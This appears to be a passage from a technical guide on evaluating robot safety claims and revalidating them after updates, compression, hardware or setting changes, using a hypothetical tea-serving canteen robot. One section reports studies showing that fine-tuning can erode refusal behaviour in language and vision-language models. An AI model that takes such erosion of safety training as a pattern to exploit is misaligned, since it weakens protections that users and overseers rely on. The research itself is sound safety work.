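Li, Hsu and colleagues built SIMPLER, which simulates two widely used robot test set-ups (*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, 2024). They adjusted the simulated arm's stiffness and damping until recorded commands moved it much as they had moved the real arm. They also put photographs of the real room behind the simulated objects and matched colours and textures.

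On one of the set-ups, the simulated and real success rates of six policies had an average correlation of 0.924, where 1 would mean that the results lay on a rising straight line. A less demanding method measures how far a policy's proposed actions differ from those in recorded demonstrations. Its correlation with real success was only 0.308.

This was a strong result in 2024, but it doesn't guarantee that simulated and real results will match for the next policy. Zhou and colleagues later compared SIMPLER with their AutoEval cell. One policy did very badly in simulation at putting a toy eggplant in a sink, but often succeeded on the real robot. They concluded that SIMPLER's reliability depends on the policy. They also noted that liquids are hard to simulate, which is a problem for testing a robot that carries tea.

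Video models avoid the need to program the physics. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained its Veo video generator to predict what a robot's cameras will show after each motion. The policy acts on the generated images, and its actions determine the next ones. The researchers checked the predictions against more than 1,600 real trials, covering eight versions of a policy and five tasks. The video model accurately ranked the versions and predicted which changes to a scene would hurt performance most. However, the predicted success rates were lower than the real ones. Each episode lasted only eight seconds, people scored the videos, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere in them.

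Results since then have been mixed. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 between predicted and real success for six policies, each with 90 sessions. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven video-based world models with a conventional simulator, and the highest correlation was 0.597. Two runs of the simulator correlated at 0.942, so chance explains little of the difference.

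The two studies' different methods may explain much of the gap. In the study with the higher correlation, the world model received motions that the policy had already chosen. In WorldFailBench, the policy reacted to the generated images, so an error in one image could affect every later motion. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) similarly warns that reproducing recorded motions well does not show that a world model can evaluate policies.

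WorldFailBench also compared where in a task the policies failed. The model with the 0.597 correlation for success had a correlation of only 0.052 for the stage of failure. World models tended to miss sudden losses of reliability. In one test, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees cut a policy's success from 100% to 0%. Four of the seven models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of just 20 percentage points. In 95.2% of all such comparisons, the models understated how much success changed.

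### Why a correct ranking doesn't give a harm rate

Li and colleagues say they aim to predict relative performance, which developers need when choosing between policies, but a safety claim needs an absolute rate. Suppose a simulator predicts 2, 4 and 6 injuries per million deliveries for three policies that really cause 20, 40 and 60. The predictions rank the policies correctly and have a correlation of 1 with the true rates, but each is a tenth of the true rate. All three policies would appear to meet version 1's limit of 10 per million, although they all exceed it.

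An assessor also can't assume that simulators underestimate success. Veo did, but *GigaWorld-1* reports that other video models often overestimate it. According to *DreamTrue* (2026), some show a robot completing a task after a grasp that failed. Its own model reduced the average error in success rates from 12.92 to 7.08 percentage points. Version 1's limit is 1 in 100,000, or 0.001%, so a 7.08-point error in an injury rate would be about 7,000 times the limit.

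The correlation between simulated and real-world results can be misleading even for ranking policies. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) points out that it is unstable when policies have similar success rates. Competing versions of a well-developed robot would probably have similar success rates.

### When a model scores the tests

People can't watch 300,000 deliveries closely, so developers increasingly ask a vision-language model to judge the recordings. *FailBench* (2026) tested thirteen models on 2,197 recorded attempts by robots. The best model's balanced accuracy averaged 0.77. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a judge identifies correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. The judges did well when they could infer failure from which object had moved. They did little better than chance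 when success depended on whether two things had touched, and a safety test has to detect whether the robot touched someone.

A robot's own report of success can't replace evaluation. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) examined simulated episodes that had been flagged as successes. In one task, 47.6% of these episodes were failures, and in another, 31.8% were. These rates come from tests with deliberately varied object positions and friction, so they may not apply elsewhere.

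A missed injury weakens the zero-failure limit. If a judge detects a share s of injuries, a run of n deliveries with none reported gives an upper limit of:

3/(sn)

A judge that detects half of the injuries therefore doubles the number of deliveries needed. If it never detects a certain kind of injury, such as one caused by a splash hidden behind the cup, s is zero for that kind and no number of deliveries is enough.

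Overall accuracy can hide this problem. If 1 delivery in 10,000 causes a scald, a judge that calls every delivery safe is right 99.99% of the time. The makers need to test the judge on scalds, which they would have to stage with a dummy hand. To show that it misses fewer than 1 scald in 100, they would need about 300 varied examples with no misses.

The judge also has to check the right part of each attempt. AutoEval's classifier checks the state at the end, which can show whether a drawer is open but not whether the robot swung a cup over someone's head on the way to table four.

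False alarms weaken the evidence much less. A judge that wrongly reports an injury in 1 in 1,000 deliveries would produce about 300 false reports in 300,000 deliveries, and a person could review those in a few days. The makers should therefore set the judge to report anything doubtful. They could also fit the dummy with force and temperature sensors, which don't depend on the camera's view.

### Is testing enough?

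In *Testing alone is not enough to improve embodied AI safety*, James (2026) quotes Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, as saying there is "a big misunderstanding that testing gets you safety". Koopman wants developers to learn safety engineering, along with cybersecurity, machine learning and human-computer interaction.

The weight gauge on version 1 supports his point. An engineer can find the fault in an afternoon by comparing the gauge's minimum load with the weight of an empty cup. Random deliveries might take months to reveal it, and the makers would still have to design a fix.

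He and colleagues give statistics a larger role. They accept that nobody can prove a complex robot safe in every situation, and they regard ordinary simulated testing as unreliable because it can understate the risk. They propose "provable probabilistic safety", which means proving that the average failure rate in real use is below a threshold θ. For some situations, engineers would use formal methods to prove mathematically that no failure can occur. For the rest, they would have to show that:

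measured failure rate + sampling error + machine gap + environment gap < θ

The measured rate comes from simulation. The sampling error is the uncertainty from running a limited number of trials. The two gaps are the errors caused by differences between the simulated and real robot and between the simulated and real surroundings.

The proposal addresses a weakness of importance sampling, because a proof that ordinary deliveries are safe would remove the need to test them so heavily. The inequality also shows that running more simulated trials reduces the sampling error but leaves both gaps unchanged.

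Bounding those gaps may be as hard as the original problem. If version 1's makers compared injury counts in the simulator with those in the canteen, they would need roughly as many real deliveries as before. He and his colleagues suggest measuring the sources of each gap separately, such as errors in perception or control, but this is a research plan they have not demonstrated on a complete robot. They also say developers would have to repeat the verification after every update.

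Koopman's view is compatible with this proposal, since he and his colleagues also want safer models and physical limits on what a robot can do, and would use statistics to measure the remaining risk. How much testing version 1 needs depends on the safety claim.

| Claim | Evaluation needed |
|---|---|
| One policy commands a dangerous tilt far less often than another (1 in 500 against 1 in 50) | About 1,000 deliveries with each, which should produce about 2 tilts and 20 |
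| The wrist limiter fails on at most 1 in 1,000 dangerous commands | 3,000 varied bench tests without a failure |
| The robot injures fewer than 1 person per 100,000 deliveries in this canteen | 300,000 representative deliveries without an injury, or tests of the parts and a sound argument for combining them |
| The robot is safe in conditions that nobody has tested | No amount of testing in other conditions is enough |

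Testing can refute a safety claim much faster than it can support one. If version 1 met its limit, the chance of an injury in its first 1,000 deliveries would be at most about 1%. An injury in the first week of service would therefore be strong evidence against the claim.

A simulator can help find such evidence even if the failure rates it predicts are wrong. Google DeepMind's researchers used the video model Veo to test a policy in edited scenes that contained hazards. In one video, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly and touched a person's hand. The researchers then recreated the scene with props, and the real robot behaved the same way.

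## What can an update or a new setting change?

Developers usually respond to a fault like that one with an update, retraining the policy on better examples and checking that the fault is gone. But retraining may change the policy's behavior in situations where nobody intended a change. Tilting the camera or moving the robot to another building may also change how it behaves, even if the policy stays the same.

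### How training on one task alters another

A neural network uses many of the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, for every task. Adjusting them for one task therefore changes the calculations for others.

Suppose version 1's makers train P1 to pick up a wide soup mug (task A), and P1 can already carry a cup level (task B). Let g_A be the gradient for task A, which is the direction in which changing the weights would raise the error on A fastest, and let g_B be the same for task B. Training moves the weights a small step against g_A. If η sets the size of the step, the error on B changes by approximately:

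−η (g_A · g_B)

The product g_A · g_B is positive when the two directions broadly agree, so a training step that improves picking up the soup mug also improves carrying. When the product is negative, the same step makes carrying worse. If the new training data include no examples of carrying, nothing in the training counteracts the damage, and thousands of small steps can add up to the loss of the skill, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

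A cloned policy also learns how often one motion follows another. In P1's original recordings, a person who picked up a cup nearly always then set it down. If the new recordings all end with the soup mug in the air, holding on becomes the most common action after a grasp. P1 might then reach table four and keep holding the tea.

### Better on average, worse in places

A negative flip is a case that the old version handled correctly and the new version gets wrong. Suppose the makers run P1 and its retrained successor through the same 10,000 test deliveries. Failures fall from 500 to 400, but 200 of the 400 are negative flips.

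| | New version succeeds | New version fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 succeeded | 9,300 | 200 | 9,500 |
| P1 failed | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Total | 9,600 | 400 | 10,000 |

The update fixed 300 deliveries and broke 200, so 2% of all deliveries got worse while the average improved. The negative-flip rate, as defined by Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counts only the cases that the old version got right:

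200 / 9,500 = 2.1%

An update that fixed 100 deliveries and broke none would have the same average. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) gives a similar example of two updates with the same net effect, one breaking 1 case in 10 and the other 3 in 10.

The count also does not measure severity. If P1 had failed to pick up the cup in the 300 deliveries that the update fixed, and the robot now tilts the cup in the 200 that it broke, the update makes the robot more dangerous even though it cuts failures by a fifth.

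Sheng and Lu measured negative flips in language models, not robots. They compared successive releases of open models, including Llama 3 and 3.1, on multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. Average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 percentage points in the five updates they mainly studied. But on one set of programming problems, the old versions had solved 121 to 296 problems, and the new versions failed 17 to 40 of those. In another test, Qwen2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but Qwen3 chose the howler monkey.

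Developers who retest only borderline cases after an update could miss some flips. On multiple-choice questions, the old model's low confidence was a fairly good sign that an answer would flip, but on programming problems it was often little better than chance. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that updated image classifiers can also misclassify images that the old model classified correctly with high confidence, and that flips are most likely when developers add new categories. The nearest equivalent for a robot would be adding new tasks, which is one of the main reasons for updating it.

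### What fine-tuning did to robot policies

In *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation*, Garg, Xing and colleagues (2026) measured forgetting on a physical robot. They first ran π0.5 on a two-armed robot called ALOHA without extra training. The policy usually reached for the right object but grasped nothing, which they say may be due to differences in the gripper and the position of the overhead camera. They then fine-tuned the policy on 30 demonstrations, about two minutes of recordings, in which a person picked up a red or green cube.

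Another version was trained on the same demonstrations plus the original policy's own attempts to pick up and place objects. Each figure in the table comes from 20 trials.

| What the robot did | Before fine-tuning | After training on picking | After training on picking and its own attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked up the requested cube | 0% | 65% | 90% |
| Reached for the right object when it was a new one | 70% | 50% | 55% |
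| Moved to the right container after trying to pick up an object | 25% | 0% | 90% |
| Put the object in the container | 0% | 0% | 55% |
| Moved to the basket after trying to pick up laundry | 30% | 50% | 95% |

Training on picking taught the robot to grasp but removed the placing motion in the container task. The loss was limited, because the original policy had attempted that motion in only 5 of 20 trials and had never completed the task. In the laundry task, the robot moved towards the basket more often after the same training. Fine-tuning can therefore remove a motion it does not target, but the experiment does not show that it removed placing in general.

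The evidence from simulation is stronger because the policy had clearly learned the old tasks. Garg and colleagues trained π0.5 on ten tasks, and it succeeded in 90.8% of attempts. After they fine-tuned it to stack blocks, it succeeded at stacking in 93% of attempts, but its average success rate on the ten old tasks fell to 16.6%, with six of them at zero.

Mixing in ten of the policy's own attempts at each old task raised that average to 70.6%, still 20 points lower than before the update. The method is useful for a company that buys a policy without its training data, but it can also preserve unwanted behavior. On the physical robot, the researchers had to discard recordings of unsafe contact, such as a gripper wedged against the basket's rim. None of the recordings showed what to do after placing an object, so the robot sometimes picked it up again. Version 1 could likewise put down a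 cup and pick it up again when a customer was about to drink from it.

Forgetting can also affect tasks that nobody thinks to retest. Garg and colleagues trained a comparison policy on human demonstrations of all the picking and placing tasks, then instructed it to push containers. Six people rated the recordings without knowing which policy had produced them. The comparison policy attempted to push in 38% of the rated trials and picked the container up in 43%. The policy trained partly on its own attempts pushed in 82%, although its new training data had no examples of pushing either. The comparison policy would have done better on a test of picking and placing alone.

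### Keeping what the base model knew

Most VLA policies start as vision-language models, which developers then train on robot recordings. That training can erase much of what the base model could do. *Actions as Language* (Hancock, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested several such policies on 12 standard sets of questions about images. OpenVLA scored zero on 10 of them, including some on which its base model had scored above 50%. A policy that scores zero may still have some of the knowledge it needs but no longer produce readable answers.

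Hancock and colleagues traced the problem to the difference between robot data and the text and images used to train the base model. They rewrote the robot's motions as sentences, such as an instruction to move forward by 4.2 centimetres. They then kept the original weights fixed and trained only a small set of added ones. The resulting policy kept more than 85% of the base model's performance on the image questions.

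They also ran more than 800 trials on a real robot arm. In one task, the arm had to pick up the object above a picture of Ash Ketchum, a cartoon character who did not appear in the robot data. The new policy succeeded in 60% of trials. A version that coded motions as rarely used symbols scored about as well on the image questions but succeeded in only 30% of trials. So a policy can retain knowledge and still fail to use it when controlling a robot.

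The method is slow, and the policy typically took 6.1 seconds to generate each batch of motions. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers almost 10 m in that time. The tests measured general understanding and task success, not collisions or injuries. There is reason to hope that a policy that can still answer questions about kettles will handle them carefully, but its makers would have to test whether it does.

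### What happened to refusals in language models

Concern that fine-tuning could undo safety training began with chatbots. *RefusalGuard* (2026) cites an early study of language models by Qi and colleagues (2023), along with later work, as evidence that even harmless fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests. A small number of harmful examples can have a much larger effect.

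Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, fine-tuned Gemma 3, a small open model from Google that takes images as well as text, on photographs of faces paired with racist answers. They asked it unrelated questions, and another model scored each answer from 0 (harmless) to 100. For each question, they kept the worst of three answers.

The original model averaged 1.4 on questions with images, where a higher score is worse. After fine-tuning, it averaged 70.7 on questions with images and 41.2 on text alone. When fine-tuning changed fewer of the model's parameters, the text score was only 1.2, but the image score was still 39.1. A developer who tested this second version only on text would have concluded that fine-tuning had done no harm.

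This was a deliberate attempt to damage a model, so the scores don't predict what ordinary robot demonstrations would do. The paper also reports a large effect when only 10% of the training examples were harmful. But it gives exactly the same score for that experiment as for the one with fewer trainable parameters, so the 10% result needs checking. Further training on harmless data reduced the damage but didn't fully remove it.

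These experiments involved no robot. They apply more directly to R1 than to P1, because R1 answers in words and learned in training when to refuse. If the makers fine-tuned R1 on the canteen's menu, they could not assume it would still refuse to put tea beside a sleeping customer's head. P1 never refused anything in words, but it might lose a habit such as slowing down near people. Neither the chatbot studies nor the robot studies above tested for that loss.

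### Changes that need no retraining

Some changes alter a robot's behaviour without further training. Compression is common because a large policy may not fit in the memory of the robot's computer. Quantization compresses a model by storing its weights with fewer bits, which rounds each weight slightly.

In *LoopQ*, Bukhari, Almgren and Ali-Eldin (2026) tested several ways of quantizing four policies in more than 180,000 simulated episodes. They ran each quantized policy and its original on the same tasks, first in standard LIBERO and then in LIBERO-Plus, which varies the camera, lighting, wording and other conditions. The table gives some of the changes in success rate, in percentage points.

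| Policy and method of compression | Standard LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, plain rounding to 4 bits | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| π0.5, ActQuant at 4 bits | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| π0.5, ActQuant at 3 bits | −2.5 | −5.3 |
| GR00T N1.5, QuantVLA at 4 bits | −0.2 | −4.2 |
| UniVLA, AWQ at 4 bits | −0.7 | −4.3 |

Compression does not always do damage. Plain rounding to 4 bits did no measurable harm to π0.5. ActQuant and QuantVLA, two compression methods designed for robot policies, did worse than plain rounding in several comparisons. Some losses hardly showed in the standard LIBERO test. Bukhari and colleagues suggest that a small error changes the outcome mainly when the policy is already unsure what to do, and the test contains few such moments. The policy would probably face more of them during a busy lunch hour in the canteen.

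Stronger compression can do much more damage. *Quantizing in the Loop* (2026) reports that storing a whole policy with 2 bits per weight cut success under altered conditions by 4 to 62 points, even with the best existing methods. Rounding the weights introduces small errors that build up as the policy runs, the same drift seen in other cloned policies.

*QVLA* (2026) found that when a compressed policy failed a task the original could do, it almost always failed while grasping an object, making contact or setting the object down. The gripper sometimes overshot its target. For version 1, that could mean knocking over a full cup while reaching for it.

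Compression can bring back behaviour that developers have removed. *VLA-Forget* (Ranjan and Polyzou, 2026) describes a way to make a policy unlearn an unwanted response, such as picking up the red cup when asked for the blue one, and reports that it reduced the return of such responses after quantization by 55% compared with other strong methods. If the robot will run the compressed policy, a test showing that the unwanted response is gone would therefore have to use that version.

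#### Software, hardware and timing

The program that runs a model can also affect its performance. Bukhari and colleagues ran the same uncompressed π0.5 file on two such programs. The model scored nearly the same with both on standard LIBERO, but on LIBERO-Plus it succeeded in 86.6% of tasks with one and 82.9% with the other. One program used the same random numbers for every batch of motions, and the two may have prepared the camera images differently. The researchers consider these likely causes but have not fully explained the gap.

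The policy typically took 81 milliseconds to respond on one program, 99 on another and 47 on a third, which compiled the model first. A robot base moving at 1 m/s would travel about 5 cm in the difference between the slowest and fastest times. Every compressed version of π0.5 ran more slowly than the original on one data-centre processor, although developers often compress a policy to make it faster. The same 4-bit files ran slightly faster with suitable software on a second processor, and up to 1.9 times slower on a chip built for robots. A response time in the safety case is therefore valid only for the hardware and software on which the makers measured it.

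The server running one compressed version of π0.5 crashed when a single camera frame produced a number too large for the program's number format. Bukhari and colleagues had already compared the compressed policy's motions with recorded ones, but this had not revealed the problem. If P1 stopped producing motions halfway to table four, the outcome would depend on what the controller does when it receives no commands.

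A setting can also change timing. Garg and colleagues' robot carried out 25 motions, at 30 to 50 a second, before the policy processed new images. At 50 motions a second, the policy would process new images every 0.5 seconds. If engineers reduced the rate to 30 to spare the motors, it would do so every 0.83 seconds. A walking person covers 0.8 m in the shorter interval and 1.3 m in the longer one.

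#### Prompts, sensors and firmware

A prompt edit can be a safety-related change even though it alters only text. In the ETRI study, adding one cautionary sentence made SmolVLA fail at almost every task. Gao and colleagues point out that records and skills stored in a robot's memory can also influence later decisions without any change to the model's weights. If R1 keeps notes on where customers sit, it may plan differently on Friday than it did on Monday, with no new version in between.

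Moving a sensor changes the policy's input. In one simulation, Garg and colleagues pointed the head camera straight down and changed nothing else. Average success on the ten original tasks fell from 90.8% to 51.6%. Success at placing a plate fell only from 100% to 90%, but success at placing a cup fell from 98% to 24%. An employee who knocked version 1's camera while cleaning could cause a similar change without knowing it.

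Controller firmware, the built-in software that drives the motors, can undermine a protective function without affecting either model. Suppose the wrist limiter starts to act when a cup is 5 degrees from upright and needs 0.05 seconds to stop the wrist. If the wrist turns at no more than 90 degrees a second, the cup tilts at most another 4.5 degrees, which keeps it within the 10-degree limit. An update to controller software C1 that raised the top speed to 180 degrees a second would let the cup reach 14 degrees, even if P1's commands and the limiter's software stayed the same.

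#### When a supplier replaces a hosted model

If R1 runs on its supplier's computers, the supplier can replace it while the robot is at work. The new model, R2, may score higher on all the supplier's tests but word its instructions differently. Where R1 sent P1 the instruction "place the cup on table four", R2 might send "pop the tea down at four". A person would understand both, but P1's motions may depend on the wording. R2 may also check the cameras less often, or recognise a sleeping customer but word its refusal in a way the robot's software doesn't detect. The supplier's tests of R2 and the makers' tests of P1 could both be accurate without anyone having tested the two together.

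The makers would also find it hard to predict which decisions had changed. Sheng and Lu examined warning signs that come from a model's internal calculations. They chose models that anyone can download because, they note, models available only over the internet don't expose those calculations. Version 1's makers could ask the supplier to keep R1 available, or at least to announce any replacement, so that "R1" in the safety claim still refers to the model they tested.

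### When the body changes

A skill may fail even if the model stays the same, because the robot or its setting has changed. Gao and colleagues note that a robot may recognise a new cup without knowing how to grip it, and that one arm may be unable to reach where another can. A heavier payload can also lengthen the stopping distance, as the crate of crockery did. A new gripper might hold the same cup less firmly or cover part of the camera's view.

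Skills can now move between robot bodies quickly. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 policy typically adapts to new two-armed robots with fewer than 200 examples. According to Parada, this works even when the new robot has a very different shape, different sensors and a different number of joints.

Google DeepMind reports the policy's success rates on two robots it had not encountered before adaptation. As developers spent more time on each task, the success rate rose from 6.7% to 53.3% on a robot called SO101 and from 24.4% to 75.6% on one made by Dexmate. The previous generation reached only 6.7% on the SO101 and 33.3% on the Dexmate robot, so the improvement in learning is large. Even at the highest success rates, roughly half of attempts failed on the SO101 and a quarter failed on the Dexmate robot.

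Safety evidence does not carry over in the same way. Google DeepMind says it evaluated and red-teamed safety for specific robot bodies, and tracked measures such as collision rates and quality of motion. Those results describe the robots it tested. Under the same policy, a longer arm would sweep through more space, and an arm with twice the moving mass would carry twice the kinetic energy at the same speed. The robot might complete its task equally well with either arm, so its makers could reach a 100% success rate without knowing how often the arm would hit someone, or how hard.

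Even if the 200 examples were independent test deliveries without an injury, they would show only that the injury rate is below about 3/200, or 1.5%, which is 1,500 times version 1's limit. If a person steered the robot through them, they don't test the policy at all.

Adaptation also changes the model. If version 1's makers moved P1 to a two-armed robot and trained it on 200 examples, both the body and the policy would be new, and the training might have caused some of the forgetting described above. Gao and colleagues warn that when several things change together, it is hard to tell what needs adapting. It would be just as hard to tell which change caused a new fault.

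Some safety knowledge carries over, mainly as a list of things to check. If P1 reached across customers on the old robot, the makers should expect the adapted policy to do so too, until tests show otherwise. But if P1 never did so on the old robot, that is much weaker evidence about the new one, because a different arm may have to take a different path to the same cup.

### From the canteen to a nursery

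A new setting can undo a safety claim even if the robot does not change. The agent in *HomeLoop*, for example, acted less safely in new homes. Suppose the canteen closes and its owner sends version 1 to a nursery for children under five, to take drinks to the tables.

Version 1's claim covers only one canteen, so formally the whole claim lapses as soon as the robot leaves. The makers need to know how much of the supporting evidence they can use in a new claim.

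| Part of the claim | What is different in the nursery | What no longer holds |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | Nothing, if the makers keep the same models, software and parts | Nothing from this change alone |
| Task | Light plastic beakers and lower tables | P1's delivery results with ceramic cups at canteen tables |
| Place | Rugs and toys on the floor, and dim light at nap time | The conditions of a level floor and at least 300 lux |
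| People | Small children who run, crawl and grab | The measured rate of dangerous tilts near people, and the assumption that people are adults |
| Supervision | An employee who is also looking after children | The assumption that someone can reach the stop button in time |
| Protective functions | Beakers that may not register on the weight gauge, and people the scanner may detect too late | The assessments of the wrist limiter and the slow-down distance for this use |
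| Harm | A splash that may cause a worse scald | The judgement that counting injuries alone, whatever their severity, is good enough |
| Limit | Children who cannot accept a risk for themselves | The canteen's decision that 1 injury per 100,000 deliveries is acceptable |

The change in who is near the robot weakens the claim most. In the canteen, they were mostly seated adults, whereas a child may pull at the arm or stand with her face level with the cup. P1's weights are the same, but its rate of 1 dangerous tilt in 500 deliveries depended on both P1 and its surroundings.

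The scanner still slows the base when a person comes within 1.5 m, but a child running at 3 m/s covers that distance in half a second. A child lying on the floor may also be partly below the scanner's beam. A safety-rated function can therefore keep its rating in a nursery but give much less protection, because the rating covers only how reliably the function works, not whether it is enough for that setting.

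The beakers raise the same problem as nearly empty cups. If even a full plastic beaker is too light to switch on the wrist limiter, the limiter would be off for every delivery. The bench tests with 3,000 dangerous commands would still be accurate for ceramic cups, but they would not be useful evidence about the nursery's deliveries.

Lukewarm milk would remove much of the risk of scalding and would be a better safety measure than anything the makers could do to P1. They would then have to look again at the other hazards. For instance, a collision that only bruises an adult's shin could knock a toddler over.

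If the makers collected new evidence in the nursery itself, the robot would need 30 years to make 300,000 deliveries, at 40 a day for 250 days a year, and the children would bear the risk in the meantime. Staged trials with dummies or in an empty nursery would be safer, but the makers would first have to learn how children behave around a moving robot.

Some results should still be useful. The makers can reuse the unloaded base's braking measurements wherever the floor is similar, and they can reuse the stop button measurement because the force needed to press it hasn't changed. They could also restrict the job so that more of the old evidence applies. If version 1 served tea in ceramic cups to staff after the children had gone home, everyone present would again be an adult and the limiter would work as it did in the canteen. The new claim would then depend on someone checking that every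 child had left.

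## Which checks must be repeated after a change?

Most updates replace some of the robot's software and leave its hardware and the canteen unchanged, unlike sending version 1 to a nursery, which would change almost everything except the robot. Suppose P1 sometimes sets cups down too near the edge of a table. The makers record 300 demonstrations of better placement, retrain P1 on the old and new recordings, and call the result P2. Version 2 is the same robot with P2 installed.

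The makers now have to revalidate the robot, that is, show again that the safety claim holds. They could repeat every test they ran on version 1, or only the tests whose results the new policy could change. Targeted retesting takes much less work, but the makers must know what changed and which parts of the safety case relied on it.

### Recording both versions

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists control settings, firmware, camera placement, payloads, network conditions and staff procedures among the details that can materially change test results. The makers therefore record all of these for both versions and compare the records line by line.

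| Item | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy weights | P1 | P2 |
| Table for scaling the policy's outputs | A1 | A2 |
| Reasoning model and its prompt | R1 | R1 |
| Controller software | C1 | C1 |
| Arm, gripper, base, cameras and scanner | As assessed | Same |
| Cups, floor, lighting and staff checks | As assessed | Same |

The scaling table is easy to overlook. Many VLA policies output each motion as a number on a standard scale, such as −1 to 1, and the robot's software uses a table derived from the training data to convert it to physical units. If the fastest wrist movement in P1's recordings was 40 degrees a second, an output of 0.5 means 20 degrees a second. If the fastest in the new recordings is 80, the same output means 40 degrees a second under P2's table. Restoring P1 but leaving P2's table in place would therefore double the speed of every wrist movement.

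*Same Weights, Different Robot* (2026) argues that two robots with matching weights but different conversion settings do not run the same policy. It recommends that developers keep a manifest of these settings and check it before evaluating the policy's performance. Its experiments replayed recorded outputs instead of running a policy on live images. They show that a wrong setting changes the motion, but not how often that would cause an accident.

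Comparing records won't reveal a change that nobody recorded, such as a cleaner knocking a camera out of position. The makers can catch some of these changes by measurement, for instance by photographing the same marked card with each camera before every set of trials.

A system may also need revalidation when its makers have changed nothing. In *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022) list incident reports, near misses, new regulations and a new factory layout as reasons to start an analysis. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) suggests gathering the monitor logs, the incident reports, the claims in doubt and the differences between models into one package for the engineers reviewing them.

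*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), a paper on automated driving, holds that a vehicle in service should never be without a valid safety argument. Suppose the canteen's logs showed that P1 commanded a dangerous tilt once in 300 deliveries instead of once in 500. With the same limiter, the injury rate from tilting would exceed the allowance of 1 in 400,000. By the paper's standard, the makers would have to restrict version 1 immediately rather than wait for version 2.

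### Following a change through the safety case

The makers can trace what a change affects only if the safety case records what each piece of evidence depends on. Many engineers use Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that links each claim to the smaller claims and evidence supporting it, with boxes stating the context in which a claim applies. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents such a diagram for SimLingo, a VLA policy that drives a simulated car and follows instructions. The context boxes for its top claim state that the car runs in the CARLA simulator, uses a camera as its sensor, and meets vehicles and pedestrians that behave randomly. An engineer who replaced the camera could see from these boxes that the top claim needed rechecking.

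A computer can follow these connections if engineers write them as rules. *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (Sorokin, Bouchekir and colleagues, 2024) gives such rules for a car that parks itself. Each rule names a claim and what that claim depends on. The table shows simplified versions of three rules.

| Claim | Depends on |
|---|---|
| The car perceives safely | Object detector, its data sets, specifications, operating domain |
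| The car plans safely | Planner, specifications |
| The whole car passes its scenario tests | Whole car, specifications, operating domain |

If developers retrain the object detector on new data, the change directly affects the perception claim. It also affects the scenario tests, because the whole car now contains a different detector. The planning claim depends on neither the detector nor its data, so its evidence remains valid. A change to the car's safety requirements affects more of the safety case, because it alters specifications that all three claims depend on. The software traces the affected branch of the safety case and repeats only the checks in that branch.

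*Towards Certified Analysis of Software Product Line Safety Cases* (2021) describes an algorithm that marks each part of a safety case as one to revise, recheck or reuse. For version 2, the makers would revise every statement that names P1, recheck the rate of dangerous tilts, and reuse the measurements of the brakes.

Tracing shows which evidence a change could affect, but not whether that evidence still holds. Cheng and colleagues therefore propose writing evidence as conditions that a computer can evaluate. Their example is a driverless factory vehicle that brakes when its camera system detects an obstacle. If the system detects something that isn't there, the vehicle stops unnecessarily, which is harmless only if the vehicle behind can stop in time. The condition is that the vehicle behind stays at least its own braking distance away. Suppose a second factory uses the same vehicle, but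 tow trucks there follow it at 3 m and need 4 m to stop. The condition is false in that factory, even though the camera system and its test results are the same.

Cheng and colleagues also label each condition with terms such as "braking time", so that an engineer who changes the brakes can search for every condition involving them. If all the conditions are still true after a change, the engineers only update the stored figures. If some are false, the engineers try to make them true again, perhaps by collecting more data. Some changes, such as a new kind of vision model that makes different kinds of error, don't fit the old argument, so people have to rewrite it.

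Engineers have mostly done this work by hand. *Safety Case Maintenance* (Cârlan, Gallina and Soima) reviews 26 approaches to automating it that were published between 2000 and 2020. The approaches tended to flag more of the safety case than a change affected, and only two estimated the size of the effect. Over-flagging creates a lot of extra work in a large safety case. According to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), which includes a case study of the driverless-car company Wayve, one vehicle may need more than 150 subcases. *Enhancing State-of-the-art Safety Case Patterns to Support Change Impact Analysis* (Cârlan and Gallina, 2020) suggests stating in advance which features of the surroundings engineers expect to change, and tries this on a simplified airbag system.

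Flagging too many checks for repetition wastes time, but a danger can go unnoticed if a connection isn't recorded. Version 1's makers would naturally record that the wrist limiter's assessment depends on the limiter, its weight gauge and the gripper. They might leave out the policy, because the assessors tested the limiter without it. If the cups P2 tilted were mainly the nearly empty ones that don't switch the limiter on, a tool following the recorded connections would still mark the assessment for reuse. Cheng and colleagues accept that arguments can have such gaps, and suggest repeating some tests even when all the evidence appears valid.

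### Can targeted tests be enough for a retrained policy?

Engineers can trace a change from one component to another because they designed the connections, but they have no diagram of the connections between behaviours inside a neural network.

*The missing link* (2021) shows how careful design can limit how much of a safety case a change affects. It presents a safety case for the perception part of a driverless car. The claims depend on what the car must perceive, not on which network does the perceiving. When developers retrain the network, the structure of the argument stays the same, but they must measure every type of error again, using the same test sets. A computer then recalculates the higher-level figures.

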